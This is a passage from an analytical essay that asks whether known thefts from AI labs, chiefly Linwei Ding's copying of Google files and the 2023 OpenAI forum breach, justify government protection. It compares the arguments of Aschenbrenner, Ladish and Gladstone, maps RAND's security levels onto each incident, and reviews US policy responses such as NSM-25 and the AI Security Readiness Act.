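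## How did these cases become an argument for government protection?

The argument that AI labs need government help against foreign spies is older than the cases people now cite for it. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who studied AI governance, warned in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that states would try to steal from companies developing AGI. They had no known theft from a frontier lab to cite, so they used examples from elsewhere, including spyware that could take over an iPhone without any action by its owner and a hack of Nvidia that may have involved teenagers. One reader commented that a company probably couldn't stop a state's attacks without a state's help.

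When Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he could cite a theft from an AI company. The 165-page essay remains the fullest statement of the argument for government protection. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the end of the decade. In the security chapter, he wrote that AGI secrets would soon deserve the same protection as bomber and submarine blueprints.

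### One sentence and a footnote

Aschenbrenner discussed Ding only briefly in that chapter. He mentioned the arrest just after a remark about the scale of Chinese hacking, and called the theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". In a footnote he quoted the indictment's statement that the Apple Notes trick "helped DING evade immediate detection". He thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, so if stealing was that easy there, it would be easier elsewhere.

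Aschenbrenner's account is slightly inaccurate. He wrote that Ding stole "key AI code", but prosecutors listed specifications and design documents. He also wrote that Ding was caught only because he did "a bunch of other stupid things", such as founding companies in China. That is partly right, since a later upload and Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing led Google to the earlier files. Ding might not have been caught if he had stopped uploading in May 2023 and kept quiet.

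The chapter doesn't mention the OpenAI breach, which became public a month later.

### The argument in steps

Aschenbrenner's reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. People with modest skills and resources have already taken secrets from AI companies.
2. Intelligence services are far more capable than those people.
3. The secrets will soon decide which country is most powerful, so intelligence services will do whatever it takes to get them.
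4. Companies will not protect the secrets well enough, or cannot.
5. Therefore the government must.

The known incidents are relevant only to the first claim. The other claims rest on the record of state hacking elsewhere, forecasts, and assumptions about companies' incentives.

### What weak attackers managed

Ding had no known backing from an intelligence service, and the judge found his conduct "feeble", yet Google took nineteen months to discover what he had taken. According to OpenAI, the hacker who read its staff forum was a private individual. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) added the case of Lapsus$, a hacking group that stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia in 2022. The group got in by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools.

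If a weak attacker succeeds, a stronger one using the same route should too. Ding had access through his job at Google, so a foreign service using his route would have to recruit or place someone in a similar position, which is possible but very different from hacking a network. The OpenAI hacker, by the published account, never reached the systems that hold the models. The incidents are therefore good evidence that documents and methods are exposed, but much weaker evidence that model weights are.

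### What states have done elsewhere

The claim that intelligence services are far more capable has the best support. Chinese hackers took designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project first, then working their way towards the others. Ladish put US spending on the fighter's intellectual property alone at more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers also stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms people fill in to get a security clearance. Aschenbrenner listed more than a dozen such feats, including the infiltration of a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no connection to the internet.

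None of these targets was an AI lab, but a lab has no obvious security advantage over a defence contractor. A lab runs a complicated mix of cloud servers, open-source software and employees' laptops, and any of them might have a flaw.

These examples are the best evidence that states can steal almost anything, but they complicate the case for government protection because they are also evidence that it often fails. The clearance records came from the government itself, and the aircraft designs came from a project that the government badly wanted to protect.

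Even a state that could steal an AI lab's secrets might not try. Ladish thinks the most capable states can break into almost any target, but that doing so can be expensive. An attack may depend on a software flaw that the maker hasn't discovered, and using the flaw risks exposing it. Finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so states have to choose their targets. Whether they would target AI labs first depends on how valuable the labs' secrets become.

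### Will the secrets be decisive?

Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not do much for China. He worried about a later model that could do AI research by itself. If China stole one, it could run many copies to improve its own AI, and any American lead would disappear.

He thought unpublished methods mattered sooner. He estimated that better methods multiply computing efficiency by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. RAND's 2026 report gives a similar figure, a halving of the computing power needed every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. At his rate, two years of secret methods would be equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and four years to having a hundred times as much. For comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised computing costs for Chinese labs about threefold.

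This calculation shows the most that a thief could gain, because it assumes that Chinese labs would invent nothing comparable themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with three new, conceptually simple techniques that together improved its efficiency more than tenfold. The example supports the paper's point that a short secret can be valuable, but it also shows a Chinese lab inventing, and then publishing, the kind of method that it supposedly needs to steal.

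Aschenbrenner also predicted that within 12 to 24 months, American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026 without public evidence of such a leak. This doesn't refute him, since a successful spy would leave no such evidence, but nobody outside the intelligence services can confirm that he was right.

### Would companies protect themselves?

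The claim that companies *won't* protect their secrets rests on competition. If security measures slow a lab's research by ten per cent, as in Aschenbrenner's example, then after a year the lab is about five weeks behind a rival that took no such measures. Every lab might prefer that all of them accept the delay, but none wants to go first. Ladish guesses that reaching SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thinks ordinary business incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

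A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a harsher version. He thought the company's leaders understood the risk and didn't care, because bad security would bring at most a light penalty from the government, while falling behind in the race would mean losing everything. He added that this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

The incentive problem is real, but its size is unknown because the ten per cent and the third of a budget are both guesses. Some security is also in a lab's own commercial interest, because it keeps the lab's methods from competitors. Anthropic's security staff grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, according to Ladish, who was one of the original two.

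The claim that companies can't protect their secrets is weaker for methods than for weights, and Aschenbrenner himself gives a counterexample. People at quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. They have a stronger incentive than AI labs, because a trading firm bears the whole loss when its strategy leaks, while much of the harm from an AI lab's leak might fall on the rest of the country. Still, they show that a private company can protect ideas small enough to carry out in someone's head, at least when no intelligence service has made stealing those ideas its top priority.

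### Why it would have to be government

*Situational Awareness* relies on one unnamed security expert to assess attacks that a state makes its top priority. The expert estimated that China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI even after a crash security programme by private companies, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner added that the government, unlike companies, can vet employees intensively, imprison people who leak, and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack.

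Ladish thinks labs need governments because governments are better at attack than defence. A company can hire people to test its network, but those testers can't plant spies on its staff or threaten its employees, so the company never learns whether it could withstand a state that would. But he also thinks most of the best defenders work for technology companies, and he notes that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI. He would prefer some kind of partnership but says he has no clear plan for one.

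"Government protection" can mean several things, and different reasons for it support different measures. If the problem is that no lab wants to slow down first, a law binding every lab would fix it without government agencies having to guard servers. If labs don't know who is attacking them, intelligence agencies could tell them. Only the prediction of an all-out attack on AGI weights supports a government project.

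The known cases do not show that AI labs need government protection. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that private companies could probably learn to resist "more normal" economic espionage. Ding's theft, the best-documented case, was no more sophisticated than that, so by Aschenbrenner's reasoning a company could have dealt with it alone.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example has a similar problem. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how well graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, had no published figure to check it against, and helped steer Germany's bomb programme towards heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. The story is a good argument for secrecy, but no government made Fermi keep quiet. Ladish and Heim cite the Manhattan Project, which the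 government did run, as an example of failing to keep secrets.

### What the acquittal changes

Aschenbrenner put Ding's arrest next to a claim about Chinese state hacking, and a reader could easily connect the two, though he never wrote that the Chinese state had sent Ding. The jury's verdict in January 2026 seemed to confirm the connection. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Ding had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

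After the August ruling, the case can no longer serve as an example of the Chinese government stealing from a frontier lab. The Next Web wrote that prosecutors "proved a theft and did not prove a state", and that without the espionage counts the case was "serious but ordinary". The public record doesn't contain a proven case of such state theft.

Losing the espionage convictions probably makes the argument for government protection less persuasive, but does less to weaken the evidence for it. Even if the convictions had survived, they would not have shown that China directed the theft, because the judge had ruled in 2025 that the statute doesn't require this. But "convicted of economic espionage" is easy to repeat in a hearing or a speech, and few people who hear it will know what the statute requires. The Justice Department's appeal could restore the convictions, but it wouldn't change the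 evidence about China's role.

The ruling does not weaken the claim about weak attackers and arguably strengthens it, since it makes it look more likely that Ding acted without a government's help.

### How much theft goes unseen?

Whether the iceberg remark is right depends on the share of thefts that investigators catch. Dividing the number of known thefts by that share gives an estimate of the total. If investigators catch half of all thefts, one known case suggests about two in total, but if they catch one in twenty, it suggests about twenty.

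The public record doesn't show which detection rate is right, and a single case hardly helps, because it is almost equally likely at either rate. Suppose that five thefts happened. The chance that investigators would catch exactly one is about 16 per cent if they catch half of all thefts, and about 20 per cent if they catch one in twenty. Finding no cases would not be very reassuring either. If thirteen thefts happened and investigators catch one in twenty, they have about an even chance of missing all of them.

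Some outside evidence suggests that the detection rate is low for state hackers. Ladish points out that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of hacking, and he concludes that most state attacks go undetected. RAND's interviewees said something similar about the operations they knew of. But this evidence doesn't give a detection rate for AI labs. An agency may not succeed against every target on its list, and a victim may detect a break-in and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did for more than a year.

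A more basic problem with multiplying up from Ding's case is that twenty thefts like his would be twenty employees copying files for their own start-ups, which would be serious for Google but would not be an intelligence operation. Professional spies are presumably much harder to catch than Ding was, so estimating their thefts requires a separate detection rate and a separate count of known cases. No proven state spy is known to have stolen secrets from a frontier lab, so that count is zero. Until August 2026, an advocate could have started from one conviction for economic espionage. Dividing zero by any detection rate gives zero, so this method can't estimate how many such thefts, if any, have gone undetected.

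Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights and important intellectual property, and that the models were not yet dangerous enough for this to be a catastrophe. He may well be right, but he inferred the thefts from what states can do and how weak he judged the labs' defences to be, not from a known case.

### Claims that the labs are already penetrated

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put it more strongly in March 2024, days before the Ding case became public. He wrote that American labs were the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" and that a spy could simply bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He assumed that all the labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Aschenbrenner quoted this passage in his chapter.

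He left out the conclusion that the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, Andreessen didn't want this. He was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen argued that people who compare AI to the atomic bomb to justify secrecy should, to be consistent, want the government to take over. He presented the nightly downloads as "my own assumption" and offered no evidence for them. Elon Musk added that a state could easily steal the labs' intellectual property, which again concerns how easy theft would be, not whether it has happened.

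Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, later used much the same premise to argue for openness. He thinks American labs could never have kept their secrets because so many of the staff at Google and OpenAI are Chinese citizens, according to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary published by the two men's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He concludes that America should have embraced open-source models, which anyone can download. If secrets really can't be kept, this makes more sense than trying to guard them. The argument for government protection therefore requires both that the labs are leaking badly now and that they can be secured later. Aschenbrenner believes both, and thinks the labs can be secured because only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

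The firm invests in AI companies, so nationalization would be bad for its business. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reports that the firm also gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI. Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* that Andreessen had noticed officials in Washington responded differently to arguments about AI once someone mentioned China.

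In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, published a report based on interviews with more than 100 people, most of them unnamed, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They concluded that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

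The evidence for this argument varies widely in quality. The most useful testimony came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws. One could have given a user access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that colleagues had reported both flaws and that the company had left them unaddressed for months. His account is specific enough for OpenAI to confirm or deny. If true, it shows that someone could have stolen the weights, though not that anyone did.

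Other interviewees said thefts had happened. Lab insiders told Gladstone that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official said that, in cases that are not public, China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to students. These thefts would be more serious than almost anything in the public record. But Harris and Harris name no thief, date or model, so readers can't check the claims or tell whether two interviewees are describing the same event.

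Their broadest claim, which goes further than the testimony, is that Americans should assume China's government knows every algorithmic secret that American labs have, because the secrets are so easy to steal, and that it has passed them on to Chinese companies. In a footnote they admit to having "no specific information" about which companies. This is a sensible planning assumption for someone designing a secure facility, but the ease of stealing the secrets doesn't prove that China has stolen them.

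The behaviour of Chinese labs is some evidence against total penetration. In 2026 several of them allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to imitate Claude from the outside, which would be odd if they already had its weights and training methods. The simpler explanation is that China didn't have this material, though the government could have stolen it and kept it from the labs, or the labs could have lacked the chips to use it.

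The Gladstone report uses the public cases mainly to confirm insiders' fears. In a footnote, Harris and Harris list Ding among the public examples showing that these fears were "justified", and write that he "siphoned" Google's secrets to Chinese firms. Ding's trial later produced no evidence that any firm had received the files from him. Harris and Harris also link to a news story about the OpenAI breach, in which no state was implicated.

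They also have an interest, since they recommend a large government programme on the subject and offer officials private briefings. Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on his forecasts, and he had a dispute with the company whose security he criticized. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that builds demonstrations of dangerous AI for policymakers, so he has a professional reason to stress the dangers, though his financial stake is less obvious.

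These accounts could still be right, but a more serious concern is that they are not independent. Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner, who quotes Andreessen. Their report and his essay both contain a version of the joke that the leading Chinese AI lab is really an American one. When people in a small social circle all believe that everyone is being spied on, a hundred interviews with them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent interviews would.

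### Doubts about the timetable

Most published criticism of Aschenbrenner has dealt with his forecasts rather than his account of security. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because language models could not reason, would run short of good training data and kept making things up. If AGI is ten years away instead of three, governments have time to prepare and don't need desperate measures such as nationalizing labs or shutting out foreign researchers.

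Some of Kannegieter's technical argument is now out of date. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. Models have since beaten that human average on a harder version of the test. AGI by 2027 looks much less far-fetched at the end of 2026 than it did to him.

His other argument, which doesn't depend on the date, is that leaders who believe they are in a short race for survival can justify almost anything. His examples were the anti-communist scares of the Cold War and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. In both cases the adversary was real, and the harm came from what officials thought the danger justified.

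Aschenbrenner answers that security takes a long time to build. According to Ladish, RAND suggested that some of the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years. If so, a government that waits until AGI is clearly close will start too late, and even a modest chance of early AGI is a reason to begin now. Harris and Harris add that the money won't have been wasted even if superintelligence is decades away, because people will still want the data centres and power plants.

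That is a good reason to fund research on secure chips and buildings now. If the forecast is wrong, a data centre will keep its value, and at worst some of the money will have been spent unnecessarily. It is a much weaker reason to put researchers under surveillance or bar them from their jobs, because those measures could ruin careers even if the forecast is wrong.

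## Would state-grade security have stopped these incidents?

State-grade security would probably have stopped Linwei Ding, but so would much cheaper measures. The RAND report and its 2026 sequel list what a lab should do at each security level, so readers can look up which levels include the useful measures.

### How RAND sorted the measures

RAND sorted 38 ways of getting at model weights into nine categories, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. The most extreme include an armed break-in and a military takeover. Others are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

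Experts scored how feasible each route was for five kinds of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), usually assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then roughly averaged the scores and held workshops for the experts to debate the results. It generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant route. Eight routes scored 1 for amateurs, criminals and insiders but higher for state agencies, so a lab needs to defend against them only at levels 4 and 5.

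The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but were much further apart on the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A lab that pays for level 5 wastes most of the money if the first group is right, and may lose its weights anyway if the second is. RAND believed in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

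### What the higher levels demand

Levels 1 and 2 mostly consist of what any careful company does, such as prompt software updates, encryption, security training and an outside test of its defences.

Level 3 is the first that takes insiders into account. Staff can no longer read the weights file directly. In one arrangement, approved researchers run whatever code they like on a protected server, but only 400 kilobytes an hour can come out. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years, though a thief might need less time because a compressed or partial copy could be good enough. The lab also checks employees' backgrounds, sweeps its premises for hidden devices and hires an elite outside team to attack it. The team gets the source code and an employee's login so it can test what an insider could do.

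At level 4, the weights sit on machines physically separate from the outside world, and the hardware limits how fast data can leave. RAND suggests a ceiling of about five per cent of the weights per year. Confidential computing, a hardware technique, protects the weights even while a chip is working on them. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines. The security team has about 100 people and can veto product decisions, and the lab vets its investors.

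Level 5 completely isolates the network that holds the weights. The copies that serve customers sit inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. The lab also needs eight independent layers of defence, up from four at level 4, so that an attacker who gets through several still fails.

Isolating a server does little to protect algorithmic secrets, because researchers carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely instead on compartments, which separate staff by what they need to know. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal membership lists that software enforces. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted spy should be able to reach only one. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive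 compartments, and the measures include on-site living quarters. Each level also includes the measures from the same level of the 2024 scale.

### Which measures would have mattered?

Neither scale was written for the chip and data-centre designs that Ding took. The scale for algorithmic secrets fits them better, because engineers needed the designs for their daily work and couldn't lock them away. It also fits the OpenAI staff forum that a hacker read in 2023.

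| Measure | Level | Ding's theft | The OpenAI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sensitive work only with teams that need it | 2 | Might have reduced what he could copy | Might have reduced what the hacker could read |
| Report severe breaches to law enforcement | 2 | No effect on the copying | Would have brought in the FBI in 2023 |
| Restrict copying into unapproved applications | 3 | Would probably have blocked his method | Little effect on someone reading a forum |
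| Monitor accounts for unusual behaviour | 3 | Might have caught him within months | Might have exposed the hacker |
| Screen staff repeatedly | 3 | Might have exposed him sooner, but after most of the copying | No effect on an outsider |
| Impose strict rules on foreign travel | 4 | Would have hindered his fund-raising more than his copying | No effect on an outsider |
| Isolate the weights | 4 and 5 | No effect | No effect |
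| Require security clearances | 5 | Would almost certainly have excluded him | No effect on an outsider |

The weak point in Ding's method was copying text from Google's documents into Apple Notes. A level 3 lab limits or blocks copying into applications it doesn't manage, which would probably have stopped him from doing this. He could have looked for another method, such as photographing his screen.

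An alarm for bulk copying is less certain to work. Ding uploaded about a thousand files over 346 days, or about three a day on average, and software looking for sudden large transfers might miss that. Checking where files go would probably work better than counting them, although Ding's personal account was on Google's own cloud service, which may have made his uploads look less suspicious. Google did detect his upload of 2 December 2023 within six days.

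Google also had rules about travel and outside work, but they didn't stop Ding from joining Rongshu's investor meetings during his five months in China. According to the Department of Justice, Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, automatically limited network access for those travelling to China, and banned outside jobs that conflicted with its business. When someone's badge and login appeared in different places, its system sent the security team an "Impossible Location Signal". A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him that December, and Google found out three weeks after the last scan, by watching camera footage. Prosecutors mentioned no location alert, and the system wouldn't have generated one if Ding wasn't logged in on those days.

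Level 3 also calls for staff who can access sensitive systems to undergo extensive screening every six months. Ding had founded a company in Shanghai by the end of May 2023, and a good investigator might have discovered this. Screening could therefore have exposed him up to seven months earlier, but by then he had already made his last upload to the main account, on 2 May.

The colleague with the badge might have been a better source of warning. RAND recommends training employees to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

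Exit paperwork is much weaker protection. At level 2, a lab asks departing employees to confirm that they have returned or deleted its data. Ding signed a similar statement before he resigned, and it was false. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use his case as their example of the risk from former employees, but he copied the data while Google still employed him.

A security clearance is the one measure that would almost certainly have kept Ding away from the files, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens and Ding is Chinese. It would have kept him out without anyone detecting what he was doing. It would also have excluded his honest foreign colleagues, and it would not have stopped an American engineer with the same plan. However, Level 5 allows equivalent vetting instead of a clearance, which might have let Ding through.

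### A forum and a missing phone call

It's harder to say what would have kept the hacker out of OpenAI, because OpenAI has never described the flaw. If the company is right that the hacker was a private individual, the attack resembles those that RAND's level 2 is supposed to stop. This is partly true by definition, since RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

Limiting who could read the forum would have helped if the hacker had used an ordinary employee's account. It would have made little difference if the account belonged to a senior researcher who could read everything, or if the flaw bypassed accounts. Restricting access would also make the forum less useful to researchers, because fewer of them could discuss new work there.

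OpenAI's clearest shortcoming was that it didn't report the break-in to law enforcement. RAND's level 2 security measures include reporting severe breaches, or suspected ones. RAND published them a year after the break-in, so OpenAI was not ignoring a standard it had accepted, but reporting a breach takes almost no money or effort.

### How far the incidents go

For the Ding case and the 2023 breach, the most useful measures are at levels 2 and 3. That is a demanding standard for a technology company. At level 3, the security team has at least two dozen people or five per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and researchers can't use personal devices for sensitive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3.

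Two later cases, neither yet tried, offer more support for level 4. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room after about two days, sooner than a monthly sweep, RAND's example for level 3, usually would have. But prosecutors say the accused engineer had dozens of recordings from throughout September. A level 4 lab also monitors for stray radio signals and bans outside devices from secure research areas. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly photographed her husband's work screen, and a photograph leaves no trace on the company's network. Level 4 bans phones from sensitive areas and limits remote work to approved places, which would make such pictures harder to take. Some state-grade measures are therefore useful even against people who may not be working for a government.

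The most expensive measures, which isolate model weights, would not have helped in any of these cases, because nobody is known to have taken weights.

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart used Ding's theft from Google to illustrate how poorly labs are protected against states. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people that wants American labs to be able to reach level 5 within three years. She said the stolen documents related to "classified" chip design, but they were confidential to Google and the government had not classified them. Google could therefore decide how much protection to give them, while the law would have required state-grade protection for classified documents.

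A better argument for levels 4 and 5 is the threat from a more capable thief. A trained spy could take a job at a lab and memorise a few methods without ever uploading a file or founding a company. The level 3 measures that would have caught Ding might all miss this spy. Level 4 would at least confine the spy to one compartment, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted staff would remain difficult to detect.

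### What strict security costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much level 4 or 5 would slow a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner's ten per cent slowdown and Ladish's third of a budget are guesses, and they can't be compared directly because one is about time and the other about money. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

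Aschenbrenner thinks state-grade security is obviously worth some loss of speed. He argues that America would be better off with a lead that grows at 90 per cent of full speed than with no lead because China steals everything. The comparison is lopsided because he assumes that China would steal everything without the measures and nothing with them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a country's edge is the speed of its research multiplied by the share of its secrets it keeps, and that strict security halves the share that thieves get. If security slows research by ten per cent, it still increases the country's edge as long as thieves would otherwise have taken more than about 18 per cent of the secrets. If it slows research by a third, that threshold rises to half. So whether strict security helps depends heavily on how much theft is already going on, which the public record doesn't show.

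Safety research may suffer more than other work. Interpretability, one branch of it, tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. RAND notes that popular interpretability software doesn't meet even RAND's level 3 rules, because it gives researchers full access to the weights. Other safety researchers need to probe the newest model in ways they can't plan in advance, but they would have to wait for approvals and face limits on what data they could take out.

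Aschenbrenner responds that security also gives labs more time for safety work. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Even if strict security slowed safety research by a third, a one-year lead would still allow eight months' worth of work, compared with two months' worth from a two-month lead at full speed. But this argument holds only if the lead depends on secrecy and the lab uses the extra time for safety instead of building a stronger model.

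He also expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thinks that imposing extreme measures all at once would disrupt research far more than phasing them in. This has some technical support. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict level 4 review, because it depends on so much other code, and securing or replacing it would be a very large job. A lab that started this work during a crisis might have to rebuild its tools while its researchers waited.

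That supports starting the slow work early, but restrictions that a lab can announce in an afternoon, such as a travel ban, don't need to start early.

### Is government better at this?

The hackers who took federal clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management used credentials stolen from a subcontractor, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Multi-factor authentication, which is meant to stop someone from logging in with only a stolen password, belongs to level 1, and reviewing suppliers' security belongs to level 2. The attack seems to have been the kind that a careful company prepares for.

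The theft also exposed CIA officers, whose records the CIA kept in a separate database. A supposed diplomat whose name was missing from the stolen files was probably a CIA officer, and Ladish says the United States had to withdraw a number of these officers from their posts. Vetting lab employees could create a similar risk. The clearance form asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, so a government that collected it from every leading AI researcher would be assembling the file that foreign recruiters would most want.

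Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't resist states without government help. As evidence, he cites a different breach, in which Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives and government emails that Microsoft hosted. The breach shows that a rich and experienced company can fail, but it is hardly evidence that the government knew better, because the government had entrusted its own email to Microsoft. A government AI project would probably depend on some of the same suppliers.

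Vetting has failed inside the government too. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, and Ana Montes, a military intelligence analyst, both had security clearances. Hanssen spied for Moscow for money, and Montes spied for Cuba out of political conviction.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect. His better argument is that the government has powers no company can match, though some of these powers would add more than others.

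The threat of prison would add the least, because it already exists and did not deter Ding. Classifying a lab's secrets would extend that threat to employees who leak them without intending for anyone to profit, whom trade-secret law doesn't cover.

Clearances would allow much deeper checks than an employer can make, but Thiergart, who wants level 5 security, thinks the American process is too slow for the AI industry. She also thinks government-style compartments would reduce productivity too much, and would rather adapt what the government has and invent the rest.

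Threat intelligence is the hardest of the three for a company to replace. It would not have helped Google with Ding, who had no known link to a spy agency, but it could help a great deal against a professional spy. A government can share this intelligence without running the lab. Even for level 5, RAND expects labs to need help from the national security community, which is much less than a government takeover.

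## What has the US government done, and did these cases cause it?

So far the US government has mostly offered AI companies advice, intelligence and help, and has required very little of them. Most of its measures came after the public learned of the Ding case in March 2024 and the OpenAI breach in July 2024, but that timing alone does not show that the cases caused them.

A case is more likely to have caused a measure if the people behind the measure cited the case, the dates fit, and nothing else explains the measure better. A missing citation proves little by itself, since presidents rarely name criminal defendants in their orders and may act on secret briefings. An omission from a politician's press release is more informative, because someone promoting a bill has good reason to use the most vivid example.

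### Two measures that came first

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for the weights of unreleased models. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected those models' weights. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

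The cases probably didn't cause either measure. Google didn't discover Ding's main uploads until the end of December 2023, after both measures. OpenAI's executives already knew about their own breach when the company made its promises, which might have made them more willing to agree. But according to the Times, they hadn't told the FBI, so the White House probably didn't know about it.

These early measures also make it harder to attribute the later ones to the espionage cases. By the end of 2023 the government was already asking labs to guard their weights and watch for insiders, so it could have repeated those requests without a spy case. Biden's order was closer to a mandate than most of what followed, although it only required companies to report on their security, not to improve it.

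### A memorandum and a Manhattan Project

In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. It made foreign operations against American AI companies a higher priority for intelligence agencies and required officials to pass timely warnings to developers. Biden's 2023 order had already required a memorandum on AI and national security, so the work began before Ding's first indictment and the Times's story about OpenAI. The cases may still have strengthened the passages on spying, since the memorandum came seven months after the indictment and less than four months after the story.

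A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The original project built the atomic bomb in secret, so a programme on that model would presumably have had state-grade security. But the recommendation was about winning a race, and a country afraid of falling behind China might want such a programme even if no trade secrets had been stolen.

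Congress doesn't have to follow the commission's advice. Seven months after the commission gave it, some members were asking only for a description of what a government project might look like.

### The playbook bill

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House on 11 June 2025. It would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. The playbook would have to cover:

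- weaknesses in AI data centres and developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share
- the components and information that would help a thief most, including models and core insights about how to train them
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
- the levels of security, if any, that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI
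- what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems in "a highly secure governmental environment", with personnel vetting, security clearances and counterintelligence

The bill applies only to AI that would pose a grave threat to national security in the wrong hands. Its broad definition of theft includes the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would probably cover distillation. The NSA would have to send Congress a first report within 90 days and a final one within 270. But the sponsors added that nothing in the clause on government involvement authorizes regulation or enforcement.

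The research's influence on the bill is clearer than that of the cases. The bill directs the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to secure AI models from states, which fits RAND. Its reference to levels of security also resembles RAND's scale, and its hypothetical government project resembles the one Aschenbrenner had proposed a year earlier.

The sponsors' own explanation also supports this conclusion. In *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, the four members warn about theft by China in general terms. Their only example is DeepSeek, which they say used "illegal distillation techniques" on American models. They mention neither Ding nor the OpenAI breach, although a grand jury had charged Ding with economic espionage four months earlier. They probably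 chose DeepSeek because it was the best-known example that year, though they may have wanted to avoid commenting on a case that hadn't come to trial.

The two cases may have helped the bill a little, indirectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill and cited Gladstone AI's research on how vulnerable labs are, according to MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*. Gladstone's report had used both cases as supporting examples.

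### What Congress passed instead

Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a less demanding companion bill. It would have the NSA write "security guidance", according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Kelly's office. Neither senator cited a particular theft when announcing it.

An early draft of that year's intelligence bill included the full playbook. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, compared its provisions to "a security officer's checklist" and expected them to create demand for AI engineers with clearances.

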